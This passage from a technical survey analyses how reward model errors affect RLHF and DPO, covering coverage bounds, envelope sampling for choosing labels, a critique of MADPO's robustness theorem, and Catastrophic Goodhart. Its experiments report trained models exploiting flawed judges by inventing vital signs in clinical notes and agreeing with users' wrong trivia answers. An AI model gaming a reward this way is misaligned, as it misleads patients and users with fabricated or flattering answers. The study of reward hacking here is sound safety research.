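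The bound is very loose for large errors. In the example with rare bad responses, where $\rho = \pi_{\rm ref}$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the coverage factor is 957 and the bound is 19, but the actual regret is 1.60. The linear bound for a uniform error is 2.

It is more useful for deciding which responses to label, since developers can choose $\rho$. If they chose it so that half the labelled responses were bad, the coverage factor would fall from 957 to 2. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, they would then need an error variance below 0.01, instead of below 0.00002. The problem would also be obvious immediately, since the mean squared error on the labelled responses would be 2 instead of 0.004.

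### Choosing the responses to label

Developers don't know in advance which responses are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a developer who has a cheap scorer $j$, such as a language model prompted to act as a judge, and can afford a small number of expert labels. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge and then trains on the corrected reward $\hat r$. The developer has to choose which distribution $\rho$ to draw the labelled responses from.

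The coverage factor depends on $r^*$, which is unknown, so they replace it with the worst case over a set $\mathcal F$ of plausible rewards. For each response, let $\bar\pi(y)$ be the highest probability that any Gibbs policy for a reward in $\mathcal F$ gives it. The worst coverage factor for a distribution $\rho$ is then the largest value of $\bar\pi(y)/\rho(y)$. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so

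$$\max_y \frac{\bar\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y \rho(y)\,\frac{\bar\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} = \sum_y \bar\pi(y),$$

with equality when $\rho$ is proportional to $\bar\pi$. That choice is the *envelope distribution*, and labelling responses drawn from it is *envelope sampling*. The result is a form of a theorem that Shtarkov proved in 1987 for data compression.

For $\mathcal F$ they take all rewards $j + u$ where the correction $u$ has a standard deviation of at most $M$ under $\pi_j$, the policy trained on the original judge, and a total range of at most $S$. The envelope then has a closed form:

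$$\bar\pi(y) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\beta}}, \qquad s = \pi_j(y), \quad \sigma(s) = \min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\, S\right\}.$$

A response's probability under the envelope depends only on how likely $\pi_j$ is to give that response. The envelope shifts probability towards responses that $\pi_j$ rarely gives, by a factor of at most $e^{S/\beta}$. In the running example, if the bad responses count as one response and the good ones as another, the policy trained on the judge gives the bad one 96% of the time. With $M = 1$ and $S = 2$, each makes up half of the responses drawn from the envelope for labelling. These labels therefore reveal errors that attract the policy as well as errors that drive it away from good responses, and samples from $\pi_j$ alone would miss the second kind.

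The most labels are needed when each label corrects only the response it belongs to. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a result for this case, with $K$ equally likely bad responses. Suppose $K = 1{,}000$, the bad responses have a total probability of 0.001 under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the confidence level is 95%. After 1.8 million labels drawn from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, the final policy still gives bad responses at least 21% of the time. About 20,000 labels drawn from the envelope are enough to correct every bad response, and no distribution can do this with fewer than about 1,900. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so they should need far fewer labels.

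One way to draw from the envelope is to sample from $\pi_j$ and keep each response with a probability that is higher for rarer responses, but in some simulations this would take more than $10^{45}$ draws per accepted response. The alternative is to train a policy on the judge's score plus a bonus of $\beta\log(\bar\pi/\pi_j)$. The Gibbs policy for this combined reward is exactly the envelope. This worked on small problems where the answer could be computed, but nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale of a language model.

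### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, which wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs. Predictably, it could reward invented details. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal, but the judge gave 18 points out of 18 to a note that recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented figures.

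Expert review of thousands of notes was impractical, so GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, supplied the reference scores in place of physicians. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. In one arm of the experiment those notes came from the untrained writer, and in the other from the envelope. The researchers then trained the writer with DPO against each revised judge and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. These are the results after 128 training updates:

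| | Untrained writer | Labels from the untrained writer | Labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Reference quality, 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Original judge's completeness score | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

A sample of eight notes from the untrained writer rarely includes this kind of fabrication, so the rubric rewritten from those notes still gave partial credit for invented figures. The rubrics based on envelope samples gave invented figures the lowest score. The two arms differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The difference in fabrication is less certain, with an interval from 5 to 41 percentage points, because one seed produced 26 of the 38 affected notes in the worse arm. After only 32 updates, the two arms were indistinguishable. An earlier version with older models and a single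 seed showed the same pattern, with three or more invented vital signs in 17.4% of notes when the labels came from the untrained writer and in 0.2% when they came from the envelope.

The experiment is good evidence for labelling what an optimised policy writes, but weaker evidence for the envelope itself. In a further arm, the researchers labelled plain samples from $\pi_j$, without favouring the rarer ones. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes in this arm had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 when the labelled notes came from the untrained writer. The plain samples also led to about one fewer unsupported claim per note than the envelope. The two methods had 17 of 24 selected notes in common, partly because the researchers tuned $S$ so that the sampler would keep about 80% of draws from $\pi_j$.

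In a simulation where the judge overrated four bad responses by different amounts, labelling samples from the envelope worked better than labelling samples from $\pi_j$. Because $\pi_j$ concentrated on the most overrated response, labels on its samples corrected that error but not the others, and regret stayed above 3.4. With 64 labels on samples from the envelope, regret fell below 0.2.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

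The second experiment removes the uncertainties of training. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only the correct answer or the user's. With only two possible responses, the researchers could calculate the Gibbs policy exactly. They prompted the judge to reward agreement with the user, and gave Qwen a factual note supporting the correct answer, so that Qwen was wrong only 3.1% of the time. The main test used 58 questions.

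At $\beta = 0.25$, optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Each label replaced the judge's score for a sampled answer with the true score. With 256 labels, the error rate was still 33.5% when the answers were drawn from the original model, but 4.8% when they were plain samples from $\pi_j$ and 2.1% when they were drawn from the envelope. Sampling every one of the 116 answers at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model. The ratio, about 31, is close to one over the original error rate, as the theory predicts.

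This confirms the calculation under conditions very close to those the theorem assumes. The experiment used a judge with a deliberate flaw that was similar on every question, and it allowed only two possible responses to each question.

### The true reward must lie near the judge

The argument for the envelope assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains both the true reward and the corrected one. Dandapanthula and colleagues say this assumption "typically cannot be verified". Checking it would require knowing the largest gap between $r^*$ and the judge over all responses, which is the uniform error that average error was meant to replace. In practice, they set $M$ near the root mean squared disagreement between the judge and experts on samples from $\pi_j$, and choose $S$ to give a convenient acceptance rate. In the simulations, they calculated $M$ and $S$ from the true reward, which a developer could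 not do.

If $S$ is too small, the envelope may almost never sample a good response that the judge badly underrates. If $S$ is very large, the envelope becomes nearly uniform over a huge number of possible texts, most of them gibberish.

Even when the assumption holds, minimising the coverage factor does not minimise the regret bound, because the error variance also depends on $\rho$. The variance of the difference between any two rewards in $\mathcal F$ is at most $S^2$, and the envelope minimises the worst-case regret bound that follows from this limit. But in the running example that bound is 40, far above the 2 from the uniform error. The theory gives a sensible rule for allocating labels, but establishing that the corrected reward is safe requires testing it on the new policy's responses.

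### When the error is small under the best policy too

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can be unsafe for long responses even if its average error is small both on the data and on the responses of the ideal policy $\pi^*$.

They study *value functions*, which score unfinished responses and so can guide a model as it writes. For the KL-penalised objective, the exact value of the first $h$ tokens is

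$$Q^*(y_{1:h}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[e^{r^*(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{1:h}\big].$$

Choosing each token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}$ times $e^{Q^*/\beta}$ produces exactly $\pi^*$. For a finished response, $Q^*$ is the true reward, so at the last step, an estimate $\hat Q$ is an ordinary reward model.

The counterexample uses responses of $H$ tokens, each 0 or 1. Under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ the first token is almost always 1 and the rest are fair coin flips. Under $\pi^*$ the first token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 1 the rest are again fair coin flips, but after a 0 they almost always match one secret string. The estimate $\hat Q$ is exact after a 1, but after a 0 it gives every continuation the value that is correct only for the secret string.

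The average error is tiny under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, which almost never starts with 0. It is also tiny under $\pi^*$, which almost always follows a 0 with the secret string, where $\hat Q$ is correct. Yet $\hat Q$ contains no information about the string. With $H = 20$ and the proof's settings for mean squared error, $\beta$ is 0.0021, and the root mean squared error on finished responses is 0.0006 under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and 0.0002 under $\pi^*$. The secret response has probability one half under $\pi^*$, but for at least one choice of the string, any algorithm given only $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and $\hat Q$ produces it with probability at most 1 in 524,288. This bound halves with every extra token.

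The Gibbs policy for $\hat Q$ misses the secret response. It starts almost every response with 0 and then continues at random, because $\hat Q$ scores all such responses highly. Its expected true reward is about 0.31, which is lower than both the 0.52 for $\pi^*$ and the 0.50 for $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The estimate is accurate on the responses that developers sampled and on those that the policy should give, but it is too high on the responses starting with 0 that the policy produces.

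This does not contradict the change-of-measure bound, because $\pi_{\rm ref}$ covers $\pi^*$ very poorly here. The ratio between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ at each token grows at most polynomially with the length of the response, but the product of these ratios over the whole response grows exponentially. The theorem also does not apply to algorithms that can check finished responses against the true reward. Rohatgi and colleagues expect such algorithms to need a very large number of queries in the same example, but do not prove it.

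A weaker guarantee holds if the mean of $e^{|\hat Q - Q^*|/\beta}$ under $\pi^*$ is close to 1 at every length. This condition penalises rare large errors much more heavily than squaring does. The 20-token counterexample fails it, because the mean for finished responses is about 262,000. When the condition holds, a sampler that sometimes deletes tokens and tries again gives most responses drawn from $\pi^*$ a probability not much lower than $\pi^*$ does. The shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of exponentially.

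## What does a Lipschitz bound guarantee in direct preference optimisation?

A Lipschitz bound on the DPO loss limits how much a reward error can change the loss, but not how much it can change the trained policy. For a network the size of a language model, even the bound on the loss is usually too large to be informative. Both problems arise in Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO), which Rho claims is uniformly robust to reward error.

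### One penalty for every pair

Plain DPO uses the same $\beta$ for all pairs. This is a problem when all labels for a pair agree, because the best-fitting reward gap is then infinite and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves the two probabilities further apart. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that a high $\beta$ works better for easy pairs, where one response is clearly better, and a low $\beta$ for hard ones. Rho compares MADPO with two earlier methods that address this.

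Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. The policy's margin, $u = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$, is the gap between its implicit rewards for the winner and the loser. IPO minimises $(u - \tfrac12)^2$, up to a constant factor. If people prefer the first response with probability $p$, the average over labels pulls the policy's margin for that response towards $p - \tfrac12$. Rho describes IPO as having a common target of 1/2 that amplifies small margins, but this is true only of a single label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $p - \tfrac12$ is never more than a quarter of the true reward gap, so IPO weakens every preference. Its advantage is stability. When $p$ rises from 98% to 99%, IPO's target moves by 0.01, while DPO's target, the log-odds of $p$, moves by 0.7.

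The other baseline, Wu and colleagues' $\beta$-DPO, raises $\beta$ for batches of pairs with a large average log-ratio margin and lowers it for batches with a small one. It also favours pairs whose margins are close to a chosen value. Rho objects that a batch usually mixes easy and hard pairs, that the filtering discards useful data, and that $\beta$ can become negative, which would train the policy to prefer the losing responses. For instance, with a threshold of 0 and a scaling factor of 0.5, $\beta$ is negative whenever the average log-ratio margin falls below −2.

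### How MADPO weights each pair

In the first of MADPO's two steps, the reward model supplies a margin $\hat h = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ for every pair. The second step trains the policy on the DPO loss, with each pair multiplied by a fixed weight:

$$\ell = -\,w(\hat h)\,\log\sigma(u), \qquad w(h) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma\big(c(|h|)\,h\big)}{\sigma(h)} & h > -\tau\\[2mm] 1 & h \le -\tau.\end{cases}$$

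The coefficient $c$ depends on how large the margin is:

$$c(h) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\dfrac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(h-\tau)}}.$$

It is close to $c_{\max} > 1$ for small margins if $\lambda\tau$ is large, equals 1 at the threshold $\tau$, and falls towards $c_{\min} < 1$ for large margins. The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharp the transition is.

To see what the policy learns, suppose that people label a pair many times and that the policy can set its margin for that pair freely. Let $h^*$ be the true margin of response A over response B, and $\hat h$ the reward model's estimate of it. A wins with probability $\sigma(h^*)$, and each win has weight $w(\hat h)$. B wins with probability $\sigma(-h^*)$, and each win has weight $w(-\hat h)$. The average loss is lowest when $e^u$ equals the ratio of the two weighted shares, so

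$$u = h^* + \log\frac{w(\hat h)}{w(-\hat h)}.$$

For hard pairs ($|\hat h| < \tau$), the logarithm simplifies to $(c-1)\hat h$. If the reward model is exact, the policy's target is therefore $c\,h^*$, as Rho proves.

The table uses Rho's settings from one experiment, $c_{\max} = 4$ and $\tau = 7$, and sets $c_{\min} = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$ for illustration. The reward model is exact.

| Margin between the responses | Weight if the label agrees with the reward model | Weight if it disagrees | Margin the policy aims for |
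|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.0003 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.0002 | 13.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 9.95 |

The amplification comes mainly from the third column. A label that agrees with the reward model has at most twice the effect it has in plain DPO, but one that disagrees has almost no effect until the margin approaches 7.

Setting $w = 1$ below $-\tau$ caps the weight. Without the cap, a label that contradicted a margin of 10 would have a weight of about 1,080, and the weight would grow exponentially with the margin. Rho adds the cap because such labels may be mistakes, and a few of them could otherwise dominate training.

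The cap also removes most of the dampening that MADPO is meant to apply to easy pairs. For a margin of 10, the target is 9.95 with the cap, but would be 2.96 without it. With the cap, no choice of $c_{\min}$ can lower the target by more than $\log 2$, or 0.69. Rho's proof that the target for easy pairs rises with $c$ is correct, but the paper's description of a target scaled by $c$ holds only for hard pairs. Some dampening remains when each pair has a single label, because an easy pair's weight can fall as low as one half.

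The targets can also be inconsistent. If three responses have rewards of 6, 3 and 0, the target is 11.2 for each gap of 3 but 10.6 for the gap of 6. A policy cannot meet all three targets, because its implicit reward gap between the first and third responses must equal the sum of its other two gaps.

### What a reward error does to the target

The formula for $u$ also shows how a reward error affects the policy. For a hard pair with a small margin, an error in $\hat h$ shifts the target by $c - 1$ times the error, which is about three times at these settings. This multiplier peaks at about 4.8, for margins a little above 6, where $c$ is falling fast. So in this idealised case, the map from estimated margin to policy margin is Lipschitz with a constant of about 4.8.

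Take a pair with a true margin of 0.2, two responses that are equally likely under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Method | Estimated margin | Policy's margin | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | not used | 0.20 | 88% |
| MADPO, exact reward model | 0.2 | 0.80 | 99.97% |
| MADPO, error of 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.10 | 27% |

With enough labels, plain DPO learns the right margin, since it relies on no other estimate. MADPO adds a source of error, and the robustness theorem concerns that error.

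MADPO departs from $\pi^*$ even when the reward model is exact. In the earlier example with a true gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, $\pi^*$ gives the better response 88.1% of the time and MADPO gives it 99.96% of the time. MADPO's regularised regret is 0.062, four times the regret from training on an estimated gap of 1.5. A developer may still prefer MADPO because it earns more true reward than $\pi^*$. However, a theorem about MADPO's stability compares it with its own ideal version, not with $\pi^*$.

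### The theorem and its three assumptions

Rho bounds how much the loss on a pair changes when the estimated reward replaces the true one. The reward model has $d$ weights, $\omega$, and the policy has weights $\theta$. The theorem makes three assumptions.

- The reward model's weights sum to zero, and the weight vector has length at most $B$.
- Every reward lies between $-\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_0$. Its gradient with respect to $\omega$ has length at most $\alpha_1$, and its second derivatives are at most $\alpha_2$ in every direction.
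- The policy's log-loss on any pair, $|\log\sigma(u)|$, is at most $L_\theta$.

The zero-sum condition is meant to fix the constant that can be added to all the rewards without changing the preferences. It does so if each response has its own weight, but in a neural network, adding the same number to every weight does not shift all the rewards equally.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every pair in a dataset of $n$ comparisons,

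$$|\ell(\theta,\omega^*) - \ell(\theta,\hat\omega)| \;\le\; L\,\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma+\kappa I} \;\le\; L\left[\frac{C_1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C_2B\sqrt{\kappa+\frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma}+\alpha_1\alpha_2B}\,\right],$$

where $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{4\alpha_0}+e^{-4\alpha_0})$. Here $\Sigma$ is the same matrix as for nonlinear rewards earlier, $\kappa > 0$ keeps $\Sigma + \kappa I$ invertible, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed constants. (The theorem as printed omits $L$ from the second term, but the proof requires it.)

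The proof chains three Lipschitz bounds. The reward model affects the loss only through the weight $w$, so the loss changes by at most $L_\theta$ times the change in $w$. The weight is continuous with a bounded slope, so it changes by at most $L_w$ times the change in the margin. At the table's settings, $L_w$ is about 4.2, and $w$ is steepest at a margin just above $-\tau$, where it climbs from near zero to 1. The margin changes by at most $L_r$ times the error in the reward model's parameters. Multiplying the three constants gives $L = L_\theta L_w L_r$.

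The second inequality is a statistical bound on the error in the weights, similar to the maximum-likelihood bound for linear rewards. Rho takes it from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which derives it for a version of DPO that corrects for wrong labels.

### The floor on response probabilities

Rho calls the third assumption mild, since it only stops the policy from giving any response a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A finite $L_\theta$ needs more than that, because a probability that can get arbitrarily close to 0 allows an arbitrarily large loss. Suppose that both $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ give every response in the data a probability of at least $p$. Each log-ratio then lies between $\log p$ and $-\log p$, so $u$ is at least $2\beta\log p$, and

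$$L_\theta \le \log\big(1+p^{-2\beta}\big).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, $L_\theta$ is 2.8. Whole responses are much less likely than that. If each token has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, the floor for a 40-token summary is $10^{-160}$ and $L_\theta$ is 74. $L_\theta$ grows in proportion to the length of the response, so for 400 tokens it is 737. Even this floor requires a limit on the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities.

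The floor matters even more when the distance between policies is based on differences in probability, as in total variation. A response's score is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\rm ref})$, whose slope with respect to $\pi_\theta$ is $\beta/\pi_\theta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a floor of $10^{-6}$, the slope can reach 100,000. Two policies can therefore be almost identical in total variation and still have very different DPO losses on a pair that contains a rare response.

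### How large is the bound?

The weight $w$ always lies between 0 and 2, so no reward error can change the loss on a pair by more than $2L_\theta$. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only when it is smaller than $2L_\theta$.

The factor $1/\gamma$ makes this difficult.

| Limit on rewards | $1/\gamma$ in the theorem | $1/\gamma$ with the tighter exponent |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 57 | 9.5 |
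| ±3.5 (margins up to 7) | 1.2 million | 1,100 |
| ±5 | 490 million | 22,000 |

The last column replaces $4\alpha_0$ with $2\alpha_0$ because a reward model's margin involves only two bounded terms. The larger exponent suits Chowdhury and colleagues' setting, where each margin compares a policy with a reference and so involves four. Rho's experiments use pairs with margins above $\tau = 7$, so the factor is at least 1,100 with $2\alpha_0$, and at least 1.2 million with the $4\alpha_0$ in the theorem as stated.

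The square root does little to reduce the first term. Rho trained the reward model on 97,712 pairs using low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights fixed. For Qwen2.5-7B at the stated settings, these matrices contain about 81 million weights, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 29. Counting only the directions that the comparisons test reduces the square root to at most about 1. Even then, the factor of 1,100 makes the first term far too large to improve on $2L_\theta$, unless $L_r$ is tiny.

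More data would shrink the first term, but if the reward is nonlinear in its weights, $\alpha_2$ is positive and the second term stays the same however large $n$ becomes. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the error in their own bound likewise does not vanish for neural policies. Even with $\alpha_2 = 0.001$ and $1/\gamma = 1{,}100$, the second term allows an error of roughly $C_2B$, which is on the scale of the whole weight vector. The *Tighter Bound* analysis removes a similar term but requires the comparisons to test every direction in weight space.

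Rho presents the second term as useful in practice and draws two conclusions from it. The first is that gentle regularisation through $\kappa$ stabilises learning where data are sparse. A larger $\kappa$ does reduce $L_r$, but in a direction the data do not cover, $L_r$ can be as large as $2\alpha_1/\sqrt\kappa$. The second term contains a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ that cancels this dependence, so no choice of $\kappa$ makes the bound smaller, even for a linear reward. The second conclusion is that bounded rewards keep the logistic curve from going flat, so small errors cannot cause disproportionate changes in the loss. Bounded rewards do keep the slope above zero, but for margins of 7 the guaranteed slope is less than 0.001.

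Rho also stresses that the bound covers every pair separately, which is stronger than a bound on the average loss. It must therefore cover unusual pairs too, and for these the first term may not shrink as $n$ grows. If only one comparison tests a direction, $L_r$ for that pair can grow as $\sqrt n$ and cancel the $1/\sqrt n$ in that term, as in the earlier example of four responses.

### From a stable loss to a stable policy

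Even a small bound on the change in loss does not by itself guarantee a good policy. Let $\ell^*(\theta)$ be the average loss with the true reward and $\hat\ell(\theta)$ the average loss with the estimate, and suppose they differ by at most $\Delta$ for every $\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ minimise the first and $\hat\theta$ the second. By the same argument as for the linear regret bound, $\ell^*(\hat\theta)$ is at most $\ell^*(\theta^*) + 2\Delta$. In the example with a true margin of 0.2, the error of 0.3 changes the average loss on the pair by at most 0.15 for any policy between the two solutions, from a level of about 0.6 to 0.7. But the probability of the better response falls from 99.97% to 27%.

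Controlling the policy's weights requires the loss to curve upwards around its minimum. If $\ell^*$ is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least $\mu$, then $\ell^*(\hat\theta) - \ell^*(\theta^*)$ is at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. Combining this with the bound of $2\Delta$ gives

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\| \le 2\sqrt{\Delta/\mu}.$$

Rho describes the loss as well behaved because its gradient and curvature have an upper limit. This limit prevents unstable training steps. Strong convexity requires a lower limit on curvature, which the paper does not establish.

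Chowdhury and colleagues prove a lower limit on the curvature of the DPO loss when the policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation. The limit is $\gamma\beta^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is computed from those features. With 4,000 features and feature vectors no longer than 1, that eigenvalue is at most 0.001. At $\beta = 0.1$ and implicit margins of up to 2, the guaranteed curvature is therefore at most about 0.000001. Guaranteeing that the policy's weights stay within a distance of 1 would then require $\Delta$ to be below 0.0000003. For a full transformer the eigenvalue is zero, as it was for the reward model.

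Amplification makes the minimum even flatter. For a pair with a true margin of 5, the target under plain DPO is 5, where the slope of the logistic curve is 0.0066. The target for MADPO in the table is 13.4, where the slope is 0.0000015. The loss is about 4,400 times flatter around MADPO's minimum, so the same small change in the loss can move the policy much further.

A bound on the change in the gradient is more useful than a bound on the change in the loss. If the gradients of $\ell^*$ and $\hat\ell$ differ by at most $g$ everywhere, strong convexity gives $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\| \le g/\mu$, without the square root. With $\mu = 0.01$, a loss change of 0.0001 allows the weights to move by at most 0.2, while a gradient change of 0.0001 allows at most 0.01.

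Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, prove a bound of this better kind. They study a game in which a policy competes against a copy of itself to produce the preferred response, with a KL penalty on both. They build on the IPO loss and treat the policy as a list of scores, one per response. At equilibrium, each score equals its reference value plus the response's win rate against the policy, divided by $\beta$. The win rate can be an ordinary average or one that gives more weight to bad outcomes. They prove that if the win rates change, the equilibrium scores move by at most $1/\mu$ times the length of the vector of changes. For ordinary averages $\mu$ is $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a change of length 0.01 moves the scores by at most 0.1.

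Unlike MADPO, the game gets its curvature from the KL penalty, which supplies it for every response. In DPO, the curvature comes from the data, and only in the directions that the comparisons test. The drawback of the game's analysis is that Horwitz and colleagues measure the change in win rates over all responses, much as the bounds for a uniform error do. Their theorem also does not cover the weights of a neural network.

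### From a stable policy to good responses

Closeness in weights still has to become closeness in reward, and this step needs coverage. For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the raw-reward loss is at most

$$r_{\max}\sqrt{K/2}\;\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\kappa I},$$

provided that $\kappa$ is at least of order $\sqrt{d\log(d/\delta)/n}$, with $d$ now the number of policy weights. Rewards are at most $r_{\max}$. The factor $K$ compares how much the features vary under any policy in the class with how much they vary under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, in the direction where the ratio is largest. If responses from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ never differ in some feature that another policy could exploit, $K$ is infinite.

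They consider it reasonable for $K$ to be of the order of the number of features. With 4,000 features and $r_{\max} = 1$, the multiplier is about 45, so the bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the error in the policy's weights is below 0.0022 in this norm. For plain DPO, $\theta^*$ gives the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so the bound covers the full loss relative to $\pi^*$. For MADPO, $\theta^*$ gives the policy that MADPO would learn from an exact reward model, so the bound leaves out the gap between that policy and $\pi^*$.

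### What the experiments test

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset of human comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of summaries for 1,000 held-out posts. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a summary won only if both verdicts favoured it. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The ranges below cover five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1.

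| Comparison | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| MADPO against IPO | +64.8 to +68.0 |
| MADPO against plain DPO | +30.9 to +35.0 |
| MADPO against $\beta$-DPO | +2.2 to +11.3 |
| Amplification only, against the untrained model | +80.0 to +83.0 |
| Dampening only, against the untrained model | +48.3 to +52.4 |
| Plain DPO, against the untrained model | +42.0 to +44.9 |

The advantage over plain DPO is large. With 1,000 posts, sampling error alone can be up to 6 points either way at 95% confidence, so the smallest lead over $\beta$-DPO could be due to chance, while the largest, at temperature 1, is probably real. The full method tied with the amplification-only version except at temperature 0, where it led by 5.2 points. Rho cites this lead as evidence that dampening is a necessary safeguard, but 5.2 points is also within sampling error.

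These comparisons bear on the propositions about which margins the policy aims for, and they support amplification but don't show why it works. MADPO may simply optimise harder, since multiplying a margin by 4 has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing $\beta$ by 4. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, the net win rate against the untrained model rose with $c_{\max}$, from 39.0% at 2 to 58.7% at 6. But Rho also tuned $\beta$ for plain DPO, down to 0.01, and plain DPO still did much worse. Another possibility, which follows from the weights in the table, is that MADPO gains by ignoring labels that contradict the reward model, many of which may be noise. Running plain DPO on the same data without those labels would help to distinguish the two explanations.

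None of the comparisons tests the robustness theorem, because Rho did not vary the reward model's error while holding everything else fixed. An earlier version of the paper came closer, because it generated preferences from a known reward function, which made the reward error measurable. It used a model with 270 million parameters and a sentiment task. MADPO's mean reward was 33.3% above that of $\beta$-DPO on high-quality data, 20.8% above on medium-quality data and 10.5% above on low-quality data. The advantage shrank as the preference data got worse, but it is unclear how much of the decline came from errors in the estimated margins, since worse data also affect the policy's own training.

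Rho stress-tested the cap on the gradient by swapping the winners and losers in pairs with estimated margins above 7, which made up 30% of the training data. The swapped pairs had margins below −7, where the cap applies. With gradient clipping switched off, the gradient norm spiked by orders of magnitude in an uncapped version but remained stable in the capped one, which confirms that the cap prevents the gradient explosion it was designed to prevent.

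The test measured gradients, not summary quality, and Rho says it was not meant to imitate realistic label noise. A stable gradient can still point in the wrong direction. The cap gives each inverted label a weight of 1, so the policy learns from it exactly as it would in plain DPO. At the settings in the table, a label that contradicts an estimated margin of 5 has almost no influence, but one that contradicts a margin of 10 has full weight, even though it is much more likely to be wrong if the reward model is reasonably accurate.

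## When do the other assumptions behind the bounds fail?

Most of the bounds also assume that no reward error is very large, that the models can represent the right reward and policy, and that training finds the best policy available. Collecting more comparisons does not help when one of these assumptions fails.

### Rare but enormous errors

If $\hat r$ hugely overrates a few responses, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high estimated reward while staying almost identical to $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and named the result after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

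Let $p_t$ be the probability that a response from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ has an estimated reward above $t$. The estimated rewards are *heavy-tailed* if, for every $a > 0$, $p_t$ exceeds $e^{-at}$ once $t$ is large enough. Power laws such as $p_t = t^{-3}$ are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

To construct the policy, choose a gain $c$ and a threshold $t$ much larger than $c$. Multiply the probabilities of all responses that score above $t$ by a common factor, so that together they make up a share $c/t$ of the policy's output. Scale down all other responses by a common factor. The expected estimated reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of the responses now scores above $t$. The divergence from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ satisfies

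$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

With a heavy tail, for any $a > 0$, $\log(1/p_t)$ falls below $at$ once $t$ is large enough, so the divergence falls below $ac$. Raising $t$ therefore drives the divergence to zero without reducing the gain. The table uses $c = 10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ | KL if $p_t = t^{-3}$ | KL if $p_t = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
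| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The estimated reward rises by about 15 under the power law and 10 under the exponential. The KL divergence needed for this gain eventually falls to almost zero under the power law, but is always about 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) under the exponential.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its expected value approaches its value under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ as the divergence goes to zero. The estimated reward can therefore grow without limit while the expected true reward does not improve.

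Heavy tails also violate the assumption that a Gibbs policy exists, which is where most of the bounds start. The sum $Z$ in the Gibbs formula is infinite for every $\beta$, so the policy is undefined and the penalised objective has no maximum. Clipping the log-ratios in the KL estimate, which Tang and colleagues analyse, makes the penalty on the extreme responses even smaller.

### Light tails help only if the error is unrelated to quality

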